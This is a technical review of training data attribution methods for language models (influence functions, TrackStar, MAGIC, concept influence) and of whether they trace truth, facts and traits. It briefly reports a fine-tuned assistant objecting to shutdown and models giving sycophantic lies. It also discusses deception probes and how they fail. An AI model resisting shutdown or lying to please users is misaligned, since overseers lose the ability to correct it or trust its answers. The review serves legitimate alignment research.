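2. For each layer, measure how its inputs vary together and how the gradients at its outputs vary together. Assuming that inputs and gradients are independent, these two small tables determine the main directions of curvature.
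3. Measure the actual curvature along each of these directions, which corrects part of the error from assuming independence.
4. Split the target's gradient into components along the directions, and divide each component by its curvature plus λ.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature table would hold a trillion numbers, whereas EK-FAC stores about three million. Grosse and colleagues scored only the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a language model's parameters, and ignored the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

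On small networks and the 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as the iterative method did, and it was far faster when there were several questions. Grosse and colleagues did not compare it with retraining, which would have required too much computation. They also did not test whether the PBRF captures the parts of training that matter most, and they expected it to miss large reorganisations inside a network.

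After the curvature calculation, the developer still needs a gradient for every candidate document. Computing these for the whole training set would take as much compute as pretraining, and would have to be repeated for each new question. One shortcut was to score only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the question, but this misses any influence from text that makes the same point in other words. Another was to compress the vectors for many questions to fit in memory together, then score them all in one pass over the text. Most of the findings come from passes over at least 10 million unfiltered passages, which is only a fraction of the pretraining data.

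### What influence looks like in large models

Grosse and colleagues found that influence was uneven but widely spread. In their 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. An influence of 1 means that one extra copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. None of the passages they found for the eight questions they plotted reached 1, and values above 0.1 were rare. So these answers did not come from memorising a few documents, and searching for a single page that produced a typical answer would probably fail.

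The passages that most influenced larger models matched the query less literally. In one example, an assistant objected to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query but were otherwise unrelated. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a scene in which a spaceship's computer asks its crew to stay and a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert. Training text in one language also had more influence on larger models' answers in another. Role-playing answers were influenced mainly by descriptions or examples of similar behaviour, which Grosse and colleagues took as a sign that the models were imitating more than planning.

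A passage had a significant influence only when words related to the question came before words related to the answer. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", a page that says "George Washington was the first President" should therefore score near zero, even though it confirms the answer.

These patterns describe base models. The answers about shutdown came from a fine-tuned assistant, but the scores show only which text made such an answer available in pretraining, not why the assistant gave it. Grosse and colleagues also set aside passages whose influence fell on only a few tokens, because many looked irrelevant, but could not say whether those scores were errors. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that evaluations on pretraining data had not checked whether high-scoring passages had the property in question. A passage can score highly because of another feature that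 usually appears alongside that property. For example, a page might seem to teach a true answer when it mainly teaches the style of an encyclopedia.

### TrackStar

TrackStar, from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), makes a search of the whole training set practical by storing a compressed gradient for each document. Its developers applied it to an eight-billion-parameter model and 365 million passages of web text, with the aim of tracing factual answers. The score for a document is the product of two vectors, one for the document and one for the question. TrackStar builds each vector as follows:

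1. Compute the gradient of the loss.
2. Divide each entry by the typical size of that parameter's gradients, as recorded by the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into training steps.
3. Compress the result into a much shorter vector with a random projection, which approximately preserves the products between vectors.
4. Adjust it with an estimate of curvature, which takes one pass over the data.
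5. Rescale it to a length of 1.

The optimizer correction makes the score reflect real training more closely, because language-model optimizers also scale down the steps for parameters with large gradients. The compression discards detail but lets TrackStar compare a question with every passage, without first filtering for passages that share words with the question. The total computation grows in proportion to the size of the model and of the data.

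Rescaling gradients to unit length keeps documents with large gradients, including many long ones, from dominating the results. Suppose page C has the gradient (−6, 3) and the target again has (1, 1). Ignoring curvature, C scores 3 and page B scores 1. After rescaling, C scores 0.32 and B scores 0.71, because B points in a more similar direction. But a rescaled score no longer estimates how much the target would change, so adding up rescaled scores can't predict the effect of removing a group of pages, though the scores may still rank the pages well.

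### Following a change through training

Influence functions and TrackStar work from the end of training and take no account of when the model saw a document. Unrolling does, by following a small change in a document's weight through every later step. If training uses z at step k, in a batch of B documents, the resulting change in the final parameters is

−(ηₖ/B) (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{k+1}H_{k+1}) ∇ℓ(θₖ, z).

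Each bracket is the fraction of the change that remains after one later step. In the one-parameter example, with a step size of 1 and a curvature of 0.24, each later step preserves 76% of the change, so 6% remains after ten steps. Along a direction with a curvature of 0.001, 99% would remain after ten steps. Later training therefore nearly erases some of a document's effects and barely changes others. TracIn in effect sets every bracket to 1.

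Unrolling also shows where the inverse Hessian comes from. If training uses the same document at every step, the remaining effects of those steps add up to 1 + 0.76 + 0.76² + … = 1/0.24, which is H⁻¹ in the one-parameter example.

Exact unrolling requires a record of every intermediate state of the model. As of 2024, the largest network known to have been analyzed this way had 300,000 parameters. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a less demanding version called SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradients and curvature as constant within each one. Most of the paper's experiments used three segments and six checkpoints, with EK-FAC for the curvature. This setup takes about six times as much computation as an ordinary influence function.

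In their analysis, damping represents the fact that training ended before the parameters could converge along flat directions. After K steps of size η, a direction with curvature σ has a multiplier of (1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ, which behaves much like 1/(σ + λ), where λ = 1/(ηK) is the damping. A developer can therefore calculate the damping instead of guessing it. For example, a run of 100 steps of size 0.1 corresponds to a damping of 0.1.

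Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on models with between 560,000 and 120 million parameters. With one training run, SOURCE had a higher linear datamodeling score than TracIn, influence functions and TRAK on every task they compared. It had a particular advantage when training stopped early, a setting in which influence functions did worse than TracIn. It also did well at estimating how one set of images affected a network that was later trained on another set. That setup resembles pretraining followed by fine-tuning, though the experiment used small image classifiers. For every method, the correlation between predicted and actual effects dropped sharply when the test removed only one example.

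### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid these approximations by computing the exact slope of the target with respect to every document's weight. After ordinary training, the method works backwards:

1. Calculate how the target responds to each of the final parameters.
2. Recover the model's state before the last step, and the batch that the step used.
3. Calculate how much the weight of each document in the batch affected the target through that step.
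4. Calculate how the target responds to the earlier state, and repeat until the start of training.

A document's influence is the sum of its contributions, including its effects on later training steps. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes an algorithm that keeps memory use manageable by storing some training states and recomputing the rest.

MAGIC predicts how one particular model would have turned out if it had been trained on different data, with the same starting parameters and document order. Fixing these removes the chance variation between runs. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned on instructions. On the same tests, the best existing methods reached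 only 0.25 for the classifier and did no better than chance for Gemma-2B. The comparison somewhat disadvantages those methods, which are designed to predict the average of many runs. Even so, it suggests that much of the poor past performance of influence functions comes from errors in estimating the slope.

Even an exact slope predicts accurately only for fairly small changes to the training data, as in the earlier example of the myth pages. The correlation between predicted and actual effects fell when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 20% of the data.

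The method also has two practical limitations. First, each target takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so attributing 100 answers separately would take as much as 300 to 500 training runs. Averaging the answers into one target avoids this but gives each document a single score for the whole set. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) develops a compressed calculation for many questions. Second, training has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in a document's weight does not make the slope jump. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could often fix this by starting the analysis after a few hundred steps, but then the scores leave out the earliest data.

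### Where the remaining errors come from

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the errors in cheaper methods that follow a training run. They removed a document from one training step, continued the run exactly as before, and compared the change in loss with the estimate. The largest avoidable error came from applying formulas for plain gradient descent to models trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients, so removing a document from one step also changes the size and direction of later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that includes these effects, and the rank correlations with the measured changes improved substantially:

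| Language model and training | Step size | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error came from assuming that each training step responds linearly to a small change. This assumption was less accurate for larger steps, and the errors built up over the rest of the run. In small image classifiers, the corrected formula ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly for batches a few steps from the end of training, but much less well for batches near the start.

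This affects how developers should use the scores to choose data. In all four settings that Deng and colleagues tested, choosing examples during training by their predicted effect a few steps ahead worked at least as well as scoring them over a completed run and then retraining. For one image classifier, looking 5 steps ahead worked best with a step size of 0.01, and looking 25 steps ahead worked best with a step size of 0.0001. Their largest language model had about a billion parameters, and they did not test MAGIC. Pretraining runs are much longer than these experiments, so estimates of this kind are likely to be least reliable for documents the model saw early in pretraining.

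## Can attribution be aimed at truth instead of loss?

The influence formula uses the target only through its gradient, ∇f. A developer can replace the loss with any number that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, without changing the rest of the calculation, including the compute-heavy curvature estimate. The gap between two log probabilities qualifies, as would a smooth measure of calibration, but a count of right answers does not.

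### A true answer against a false one

Suppose a base model often responds to a question about the moon's diameter by changing the subject. Giving three pages a little more weight would change its log probabilities like this:

| Page | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quiz about the planets, in the same format as the question | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| An article that states the correct diameter | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
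| A quiz that gives the wrong diameter | +0.1 | +0.4 | −0.3 |

If the target is the log probability of the correct answer, which is minus the loss on it, the planet quiz ranks first. Even the quiz with the wrong diameter counts as helpful, because it teaches the model to respond to such questions with a number of kilometres. A contrastive target cancels whatever the two answers have in common:

f(θ) = log P(true answer | question) − log P(false answer | question)

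Influence is linear in the target's gradient, so a document's influence on the contrast is its influence on the true answer minus its influence on the false one. The planet quiz now scores zero, and the quiz with the wrong diameter scores below zero.

The contrast makes little difference when there are only two possible answers. In the one-parameter example, where the model could give only the myth or the truth, a myth page scores −1.67 instead of −1 and a true page scores 2.5 instead of 1.5, so the ranking stays the same. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, point out that text generation is different. A model can write countless different answers, so the correct one can gain probability without the wrong one losing any.

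They used the contrast to find the training examples behind errors in news summaries. First they planted errors in the training data, for instance by changing London to Belfast in 1,234 summaries, about 0.6% of the total. Then they took five faulty summaries that the trained model had written, corrected them, and searched for the planted errors in three steps:

1. Train one copy of the model for a few steps on the corrected summaries, and another copy on the faulty ones.
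2. Score each training example by its loss under the first copy minus its loss under the second. A high score means that the example fits the error better than the correction.
3. Train a classifier to tell the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest, and use it to rank all the data.

The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for the London–Belfast errors. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores 0.6.

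| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 96.4 |
| Without the classifier | 86.5 |
| Without the contrast | 17.7 |
| TracIn | 2.1 |
| TracIn with the contrast and the classifier | 86.8 |

Most of the gain came from the contrast. BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, averaged 13 across four kinds of planted error, compared with 93 for the full method.

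Swapped names are an easy case because the contrast isolates exactly the name that changed. The method also worked on errors that nobody had planted. In a data set of *New York Times* articles, 18.1% of the model's summaries named a person who did not appear in the article. Ladhak and colleagues corrected 20 of these summaries, removed the 50,000 training examples that their method ranked highest, and retrained the model. The share fell to 5.2%, though the new summaries overlapped slightly less with summaries written by people. Removing the same number of examples chosen by TracIn left the share at 17.9%.

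The contrast doesn't always matter this much. *Under the Influence* compared contrastive rankings with rankings based on the correct answer alone, in small models trained from scratch. The contrast was essential for some points of grammar, such as choosing "himself" over "herself", but the two rankings were fairly similar for facts, such as which country a city is the capital of.

A contrast also covers only the false answer the developer thought to include. Suppose a model gives the truth a probability of 0.3, a myth 0.4 and a second falsehood 0.3. If removing some pages changes these to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the contrast between truth and myth rises from −0.29 to 0.41, but the model's most probable answer is still false. The log-odds of the truth, log(p/(1 − p)), would show no improvement, because they compare the truth with everything else. However, they also count correct answers in other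 words, such as "about 3,500 kilometres", as errors. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* instead uses log-odds to score the tokens of each training document. Combined with counting only a document's highest-scoring tokens, this improved attribution.

The contrast depends mainly on someone already knowing which answer is true. This is easy for a summary, which anyone can check against the article. For a question about the world, the developer needs an answer key. If the key swaps the true and false answers, every score changes sign, and the pages that state the truth look like the ones to delete. A developer can calculate influence on the loss for a single answer without knowing whether that answer is true, but then can't tell whether the pages identified helped or harmed the model's truthfulness.

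### Aiming at a concept inside the model

An answer key covers only questions that someone has already answered, and no single wording captures a trait like sycophancy. Kowal and colleagues therefore aimed the influence formula at activity inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations, often thousands of them per token. A concept direction is a list v of the same length, chosen so that the product v · a is large when the activations a reflect a particular trait. The target is this product for a test text x, at one chosen layer:

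f(θ) = v · a(x; θ)

Putting it into the influence formula gives

concept influence of z = −∇(v · a(x)) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

A positive score means that giving document z more weight would strengthen the trait in the model's processing of x.

The directions used in this work come from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which derives them for traits including evil, sycophancy and hallucination. To build a direction, the researcher has the model answer the same questions under two opposed sets of instructions, then subtracts the average activations under one set from the average under the other. In the examples that *Steering at the Source* (2026) gives for hallucination, one set opens with "You are a Hallucination assistant" and the other with "You are a helpful assistant".

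Kowal and colleagues also showed that a much cheaper score from *Persona Vectors* is a rough version of their own. With the minus sign kept throughout, the steps are:

1. Replace the curvature H with the identity matrix, as TracIn in effect does. The score becomes −∇(v · a(x)) · ∇ℓ(z).
2. Apply the chain rule. Let J(x) be the Jacobian, a table of how fast each activation on text x changes with each parameter, and let g be the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the activations. The score becomes −vᵀ J(x) J(z)ᵀ g.
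3. Replace J(x) J(z)ᵀ with the identity matrix too, which leaves −v · g.
4. Interpret −g as the change in activations that would make the model predict z better, and approximate it by the gap between the activations on the training answer and on the answer the model would have written itself.

The result is the projection difference:

v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]

Chen and colleagues had used this score to identify fine-tuning data that would give a model an unwanted trait. Kowal and colleagues also tested a simpler score, the Vector Filter, which keeps only the first term, v · a(training answer).

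These shortcuts discard useful information. The product J(x) J(z)ᵀ describes how far a change learned from document z carries over to text x. After step 3, the formula no longer includes the test text, so it assumes that what the model learns from each document transfers equally well. Step 4 is also a loose approximation, which can fail when the gap in activations points in a different direction from the gradient.

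The Vector Filter also ignores what the model already does. Suppose one training answer scores 5.0 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own answer to the same prompt scores 4.8, while for another prompt the scores are 3.0 and 0.5. The Vector Filter ranks the first example higher, although training on it would hardly change the model. Ranking by projection difference puts the second example first, because its difference is 2.5 and the first example's is 0.2.

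In return, the cheap scores save a lot of time. Kowal and colleagues timed all four methods on 1,000 training examples:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

At these rates, a million examples would take the Vector Filter about 16 hours and an influence function about 13 days. The times for the last two methods exclude the curvature calculation, so the real gap is wider. The projection difference is slower than the Vector Filter because the model has to generate its own answer to every training prompt.

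### What happened when the developers removed the data

Kowal and colleagues used the retraining tests described earlier to compare the four methods on data sets that were half harmful. The harmful halves contained extreme opinions backed by invented statistics, bad medical advice, insecure computer code, or wrong solutions to school maths problems. The researchers also tried removing the lowest-ranked examples, which should make the trait stronger.

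For the evil trait in Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four data sets. One example suggests this is because the loss covers every word of an answer, while the evil direction is meant to isolate one aspect of it. The fine-tuned model had answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training data by topic using a sparse autoencoder, which separates activations into features people can interpret. The topics with the most influence on the answer's loss included legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while those with the most influence on the evil direction included historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

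The rankings also helped identify examples that made the trait stronger. Kowal and colleagues report in a summary of the work that Qwen's evil score was only about 1 out of 100 after training on the full insecure-code data set, but around 10 after training on just the most influential part of it.

For sycophancy in Qwen, both Concept Influence and the projection difference did better than influence functions on every data set. The projection difference did best on the opinions and medical advice data sets. Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting the model's own answers helped because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic. In Llama 3.1 8B, influence functions did worse than the direction-based methods for both traits, though insecure code caused no measurable misalignment in that model, so there was no such effect to attribute to training documents.

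The scores that need little compute did well when the harmful examples resembled the behaviour in the test, as bad medical advice resembles malice. They did much worse when there was little resemblance. When the harmful examples were wrong maths solutions and the test measured the evil trait, the Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find them, and the projection difference was less reliable than influence functions. This is expected, because these scores drop the Jacobian term. A wrong sum may not produce activations that look malicious, even if training on thousands of wrong sums makes a model behave worse elsewhere. The same problem could arise with truthfulness if the documents that teach a model to bluff don't look like bluffing.

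Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which roughly 2% to 3% are toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67 and its evil score, on a scale of 0 to 100, from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the Vector Filter rated safest also gave a conversation score of 67, with an evil score of 0.8. Needing so much less data is useful, but the evil score had little room to fall.

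None of these tests measured truth. The wrong maths solutions were false statements, but the judge rated evil and sycophancy, so the results don't show whether removing those solutions made the model's arithmetic more accurate. Data sets that are half harmful are also unusually easy to clean. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed equal parts risky financial advice and ordinary conversations, and found that a language model reading the examples picked out the bad ones better than probes or EK-FAC did. On ordinary fine-tuning data, the same methods seldom did better than removing examples at random. Results on preference data are mixed. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that filtering with a similar method substantially reduced a model's compliance with harmful requests. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement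 Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, used that method to remove 60,000 examples, but sycophantic agreement didn't fall.

### Does a direction called "honest" track truth?

Concept Influence finds the documents that strengthen whatever the direction v measures, and the direction's name is only the researcher's guess about what that is. The hallucination direction compares a model told to invent things with the same model behaving normally. If the model learned a myth in pretraining and repeats it in its normal answers, the comparison doesn't distinguish that myth from a fact, because the model would state both in the same helpful manner. If the invented answers are longer or more confident, the direction will partly measure length or confidence.

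Work on lie detection suggests that this is a real risk. Researchers fit probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, and the weights of a linear probe are a direction like v. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists features that such probes followed instead of truth or deception, including negation, how probable the text was, deceptive story settings and writing style.

As *The Geometry of Lies* also notes, some probes give reversed results when a feature that usually accompanies falsehood starts to accompany truth. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on deception in AI, found that published deception probes often raised false alarms on text with no deceptive intent, such as sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", a medieval peasant's view of the world, and an actor's rehearsal of a dishonest line.

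In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) measured how well truth directions carry over between settings. They fitted probes to true and false statements about definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing. Probes fitted to one kind of statement worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In the first, the model switched from its own answer to one the user preferred. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what the user expected.

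A probe fitted to all the settings together worked on all of them, so the model may still have a general truth direction that a researcher could miss by fitting a probe only to plain facts. This is a serious problem for attribution, because using a direction fitted that way could miss the documents that teach a model to give in to users. The mismatch was larger after post-training. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes fitted to factual, definitional, logical and fictional statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version and 0.62 in the chat version.

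*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions depend heavily on the layer and the type of task, and that even a simple instruction to judge correctness changes them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a probe fitted to bare factual statements can perform poorly on chat conversations. A direction fitted to short statements may similarly perform poorly when a developer uses it to score web pages or long dialogues.

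### How to check a direction

A common check is to compare the direction with meaningless ones. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) did this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes. Random directions and directions built from the same answers with shuffled labels had almost no effect on the trait, while the real directions had effects three to ten times as large. This shows that not just any direction works, but a direction that measured only a confident tone could pass the same test, because shuffling the labels also removes the difference in tone between the two sets of answers.

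Showing that a direction tracks truth takes stricter tests:

1. **Separate truth from its usual companions.** Fit the direction to statements with known answers, then test it on new topics where true and false statements match in tone, length and popularity. Include sarcasm, popular myths and true statements made under an instruction to lie. A direction that tracks tone will do no better than guessing on the matched statements.
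2. **Steer with it.** Push the activations along the direction and measure log P(true answer) − log P(false answer) on questions that played no part in fitting it.
3. **Retrain.** Remove the documents with the worst scores, retrain, and count right answers on a separate test. Compare the result with removing random documents, and with removing documents that have the same style but make true statements.

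For the first test, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends fitting probes on both truthful and deceptive contexts. If the model always answers truthfully in the examples, its output always matches the correct answer, so a probe can follow either one. The paper also recommends breaking the link between an answer's meaning and the symbol the model writes, so that the probe can't succeed by recognising the symbol.

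The second test can fail even when the first succeeds. Ying and colleagues steered an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the contrast by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07, even though that direction separated true statements from false ones well. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, or that the model doesn't use it to produce answers. In either case, a document could strongly influence activations along such a direction without making the model's answers more accurate.

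The third test matters most for choosing training data, since it measures the outcome the developer wants. Like the first two, it requires an answer key, so someone still has to know the truth, though a concept direction may reduce how much they need to know. A direction fitted to questions with settled answers could help score documents on questions nobody has checked, provided it has passed these tests on the kinds of falsehood the developer is trying to remove.

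## Do the methods find the documents behind a model's correct facts?

Attribution is easiest to test on simple factual questions, because researchers know the right answer and can search the training data for documents that state it. Akyürek and colleagues used the term "fact tracing" for finding the training examples that taught a model a particular fact. In the experiments so far, gradient-based methods find documents that make the correct answer more likely, but most of those documents don't state it. An ordinary search engine is often better at finding documents that state the fact.

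### The first benchmark

Testing fact tracing requires knowing where the model learned each fact. To make this possible, Akyürek and colleagues taught new facts to an existing language model, mT5. They took sentences from Wikipedia summaries, blanked out a name in each one, and fine-tuned the model to fill in the blanks. They kept only the facts that the model got wrong before this training and right afterwards. Any training sentence that expressed such a fact counted as a correct source.

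Each method's score is its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first correct source in the method's list, averaged over all facts. A method that always lists a correct source first scores 1, and one whose first correct source is always fourth scores 0.25.

The baseline was BM25, the search formula based on shared words. It doesn't use the language model, so it would return the same list whatever the model had learned. The other two methods were TracIn, which compares gradients, and a simpler method that compares the model's activations on the two texts.

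| Method | Real facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| TracIn | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Activation similarity | 0.64 | 1.00 |

BM25 was better than TracIn and activation similarity at finding the sources of real facts, even though those two methods only had to rank a few hundred candidates, which always included all the correct sources. Having them score every training example would have taken too much computation.

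BM25 had two advantages on the real facts. The training sentences and the questions often used the same names and phrases. Pretraining had also included all of Wikipedia, so the model may have already partly learned many of these "new" facts, which would leave TracIn little to detect. TracIn's score rose to 0.62 when it used copies of the model saved during pretraining instead.

Akyürek and colleagues removed both advantages by using invented facts. They made up 5,000 entities, gave each several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and varied the wording of the facts. More than 99% of TracIn's top ten results were correct sources, compared with about half of BM25's. So gradients can identify the source of a fact when the model has learned it recently and from nowhere else.

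### Passages that state the fact and passages that change the answer

Short candidate lists made fact tracing look easier than it is. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* repeated the real-facts test with TRAK, an earlier gradient-based method. TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.40 when picking the sources out from about 300 other sentences, and 0.001 when searching all 19.6 million sentences in the collection.

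The same researchers built TrackStar to search at this scale. They tested it on their eight-billion-parameter model, which they had trained on 160 billion tokens of web text. They wrote 5,415 facts as unfinished statements, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country". For each statement, they searched for passages behind the correct ending, even if the model got it wrong.

They judged the results in two ways. One was whether the passages stated the fact. The other was whether the passages affected the model, which they measured with a procedure called tail-patching:

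1. Record the probability that the finished model gives to the correct answer.
2. Train the model for one more step on a single passage from the method's top ten, with the same settings as in pretraining.
3. Record how much the probability of the correct answer has changed.
4. Do the same for the other nine passages, starting from the original model each time, and average the changes over all passages and facts.

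The table shows the results for the Wikipedia sentences and for the model's own training data.

| Passages searched | Ranking | Mean reciprocal rank | Rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Sentences known to state the fact | – | 0.52 |
| Wikipedia | BM25 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Wikipedia | TrackStar | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Training data | BM25 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Training data | TrackStar | 0.34 | 2.11 |

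BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer more than twice as much as BM25's did. Even sentences known to state the fact had less effect than the passages TrackStar retrieved.

But tail-patching favors TrackStar, because the effect of one small training step is roughly the product of two gradients, which is close to what TrackStar calculates. Tail-patching also measures how one more copy of a passage would affect the finished model. Because of saturation, this effect can be much smaller than the one the passage had during training. The researchers used tail-patching because removing passages and retraining a model of this size would have taken too much compute.

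As models improved with size and further training, the passages that TrackStar ranked highly became more likely to state the fact. But the Wikipedia results still show a clear gap between the two kinds of passage in the largest model.

### What the influential passages contain

Many of TrackStar's top passages contained only part of the fact. For facts whose two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 training passages, close to 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and about another 40% at least partly matched one of the names. These figures are approximate because a language model labeled which passages stated the fact, and a manual check found that slightly more than 10% of its labels were wrong.

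Some partial matches seem to support an educated guess. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa. The top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California, so the model may have used the name as a clue to the person's nationality. When the model was asked for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess.

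Other passages were irrelevant. The top result for the city where Cadillac was founded was a page about a comics podcast. TrackStar also found fewer passages that stated a fact when it was extremely common, probably because the fully trained model had little left to learn from them.

The researchers also traced 1,592 answers that they had marked as wrong. For 28.5% of these, at least one of the top ten passages supported the model's answer, and many of the answers were correct alternatives. For example, the answer key listed Ricky Gervais's job as comedian and the model's answer was actor, but he is both. Anyone who uses such a key as the target for attribution will therefore count some passages as harmful because they support true statements.

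*Under the Influence* cites a similar result for larger models. Ruis and colleagues (2025) applied EK-FAC, which corrects gradients for curvature, to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Documents that supported a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Ruis and colleagues also concluded that reasoning draws on procedural knowledge, meaning text that demonstrates how to solve a kind of problem. A model that has learned a procedure can answer a question even if no training document contains the answer, so a search for a document that states the answer may find nothing.

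### Removing the sentences and retraining

The experiments on pretraining data described so far did not test whether the model would have known a fact without the documents in question. *Under the Influence* tested this with models small enough to train from scratch. The researchers trained one model on Wikipedia and another on Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. Each had about 356 million parameters and was trained on roughly five billion tokens.

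The researchers tested facts that link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, and used only those whose two names appeared together in at least ten training sentences. For each fact, the model had to choose the right name from a list of 5 to 60 candidates. It got credit only if it chose correctly for all three wordings of the question, so lucky guesses were rare.

They then removed the evidence for every fact the model had learned. They deleted each sentence that named both of the fact's entities. If an entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also deleted the sentences that named only that entity. They then trained a new model on the remaining text.

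| | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Facts tested | 601 | 3,221 |
| Share of training sentences removed | 0.61% | 1.20% |
| Accuracy before removal | 18.8% | 20.5% |
| Accuracy after removal | 15.1% | 17.3% |
| Facts known before and after | 61 | 398 |
| Facts lost | 52 | 261 |
| Facts gained | 30 | 158 |

Accuracy fell by only 3.7 points for Common Corpus and 3.2 for Wikipedia, but these net figures understate how many answers changed. The first Wikipedia model got 659 of the facts right, and the retrained one got 261 of those (40%) wrong. The retrained model also got 158 facts right that the first had got wrong, which offset most of the loss.

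The researchers attribute the gains to interference between questions. If a model has seen hardly any text about Warsaw, it is less likely to name Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic, and so more likely to answer Prague. Chance probably contributed too, because they trained only one model on each version of the data, with the sentences in a different order, and did not test the effect of removing random sentences. Chance alone should produce about as many losses as gains, so the clearest evidence that the removal mattered is that losses exceeded gains by 103.

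The other 60% of the Wikipedia model's correct facts survived the removal. Some of the evidence for them may have survived too, because the researchers searched for lists of known names and could have missed unusual ones. They also kept sentences that named only a very common entity, such as France. A model can also use related facts, or pick whichever candidate is most common in general. *Under the Influence* cites earlier work in which models recalled facts even though researchers had found no training sentence that named both entities.

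Grammar was easier to remove. When the researchers deleted sentences with reflexive pronouns, accuracy at choosing between sentences such as "the boy hurt himself" and "the boy hurt herself" fell from 75% to 50%, no better than guessing. That skill depends on a handful of words, whereas evidence for a fact can appear in many forms.

### Which sentences did the methods rank highest?

The researchers then tested whether attribution could find the sentences behind the facts that the retrained models had lost. For each fact, they mixed the relevant sentences with five million others. They ranked them all by the contrast between the correct statement and a false one, using three methods: gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC (a simpler form of EK-FAC).

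Even with the best method, only 35% of the top ten sentences for Common Corpus and 26% for Wikipedia named both entities. This is far better than chance, since few of the five million sentences name both, but most of the top ten still don't state the fact.

With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both entities in the fact, and 66% mentioned only one. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, a typical result might mention Paris but not France. About a fifth of the results were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers blame these fragments on rescaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name a large share of the score when the text is very short.

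Some of the sentences with only one name may still have helped the model learn the fact. The researchers had deleted many such sentences before retraining, because an earlier study found that deleting only the sentences with both names did not fully stop a model from learning a fact. But when they scored the rankings, they counted only sentences with both names as correct. The 26% therefore measures how often the methods found direct statements of a fact, and probably underestimates how often they found sentences that helped the model learn it.

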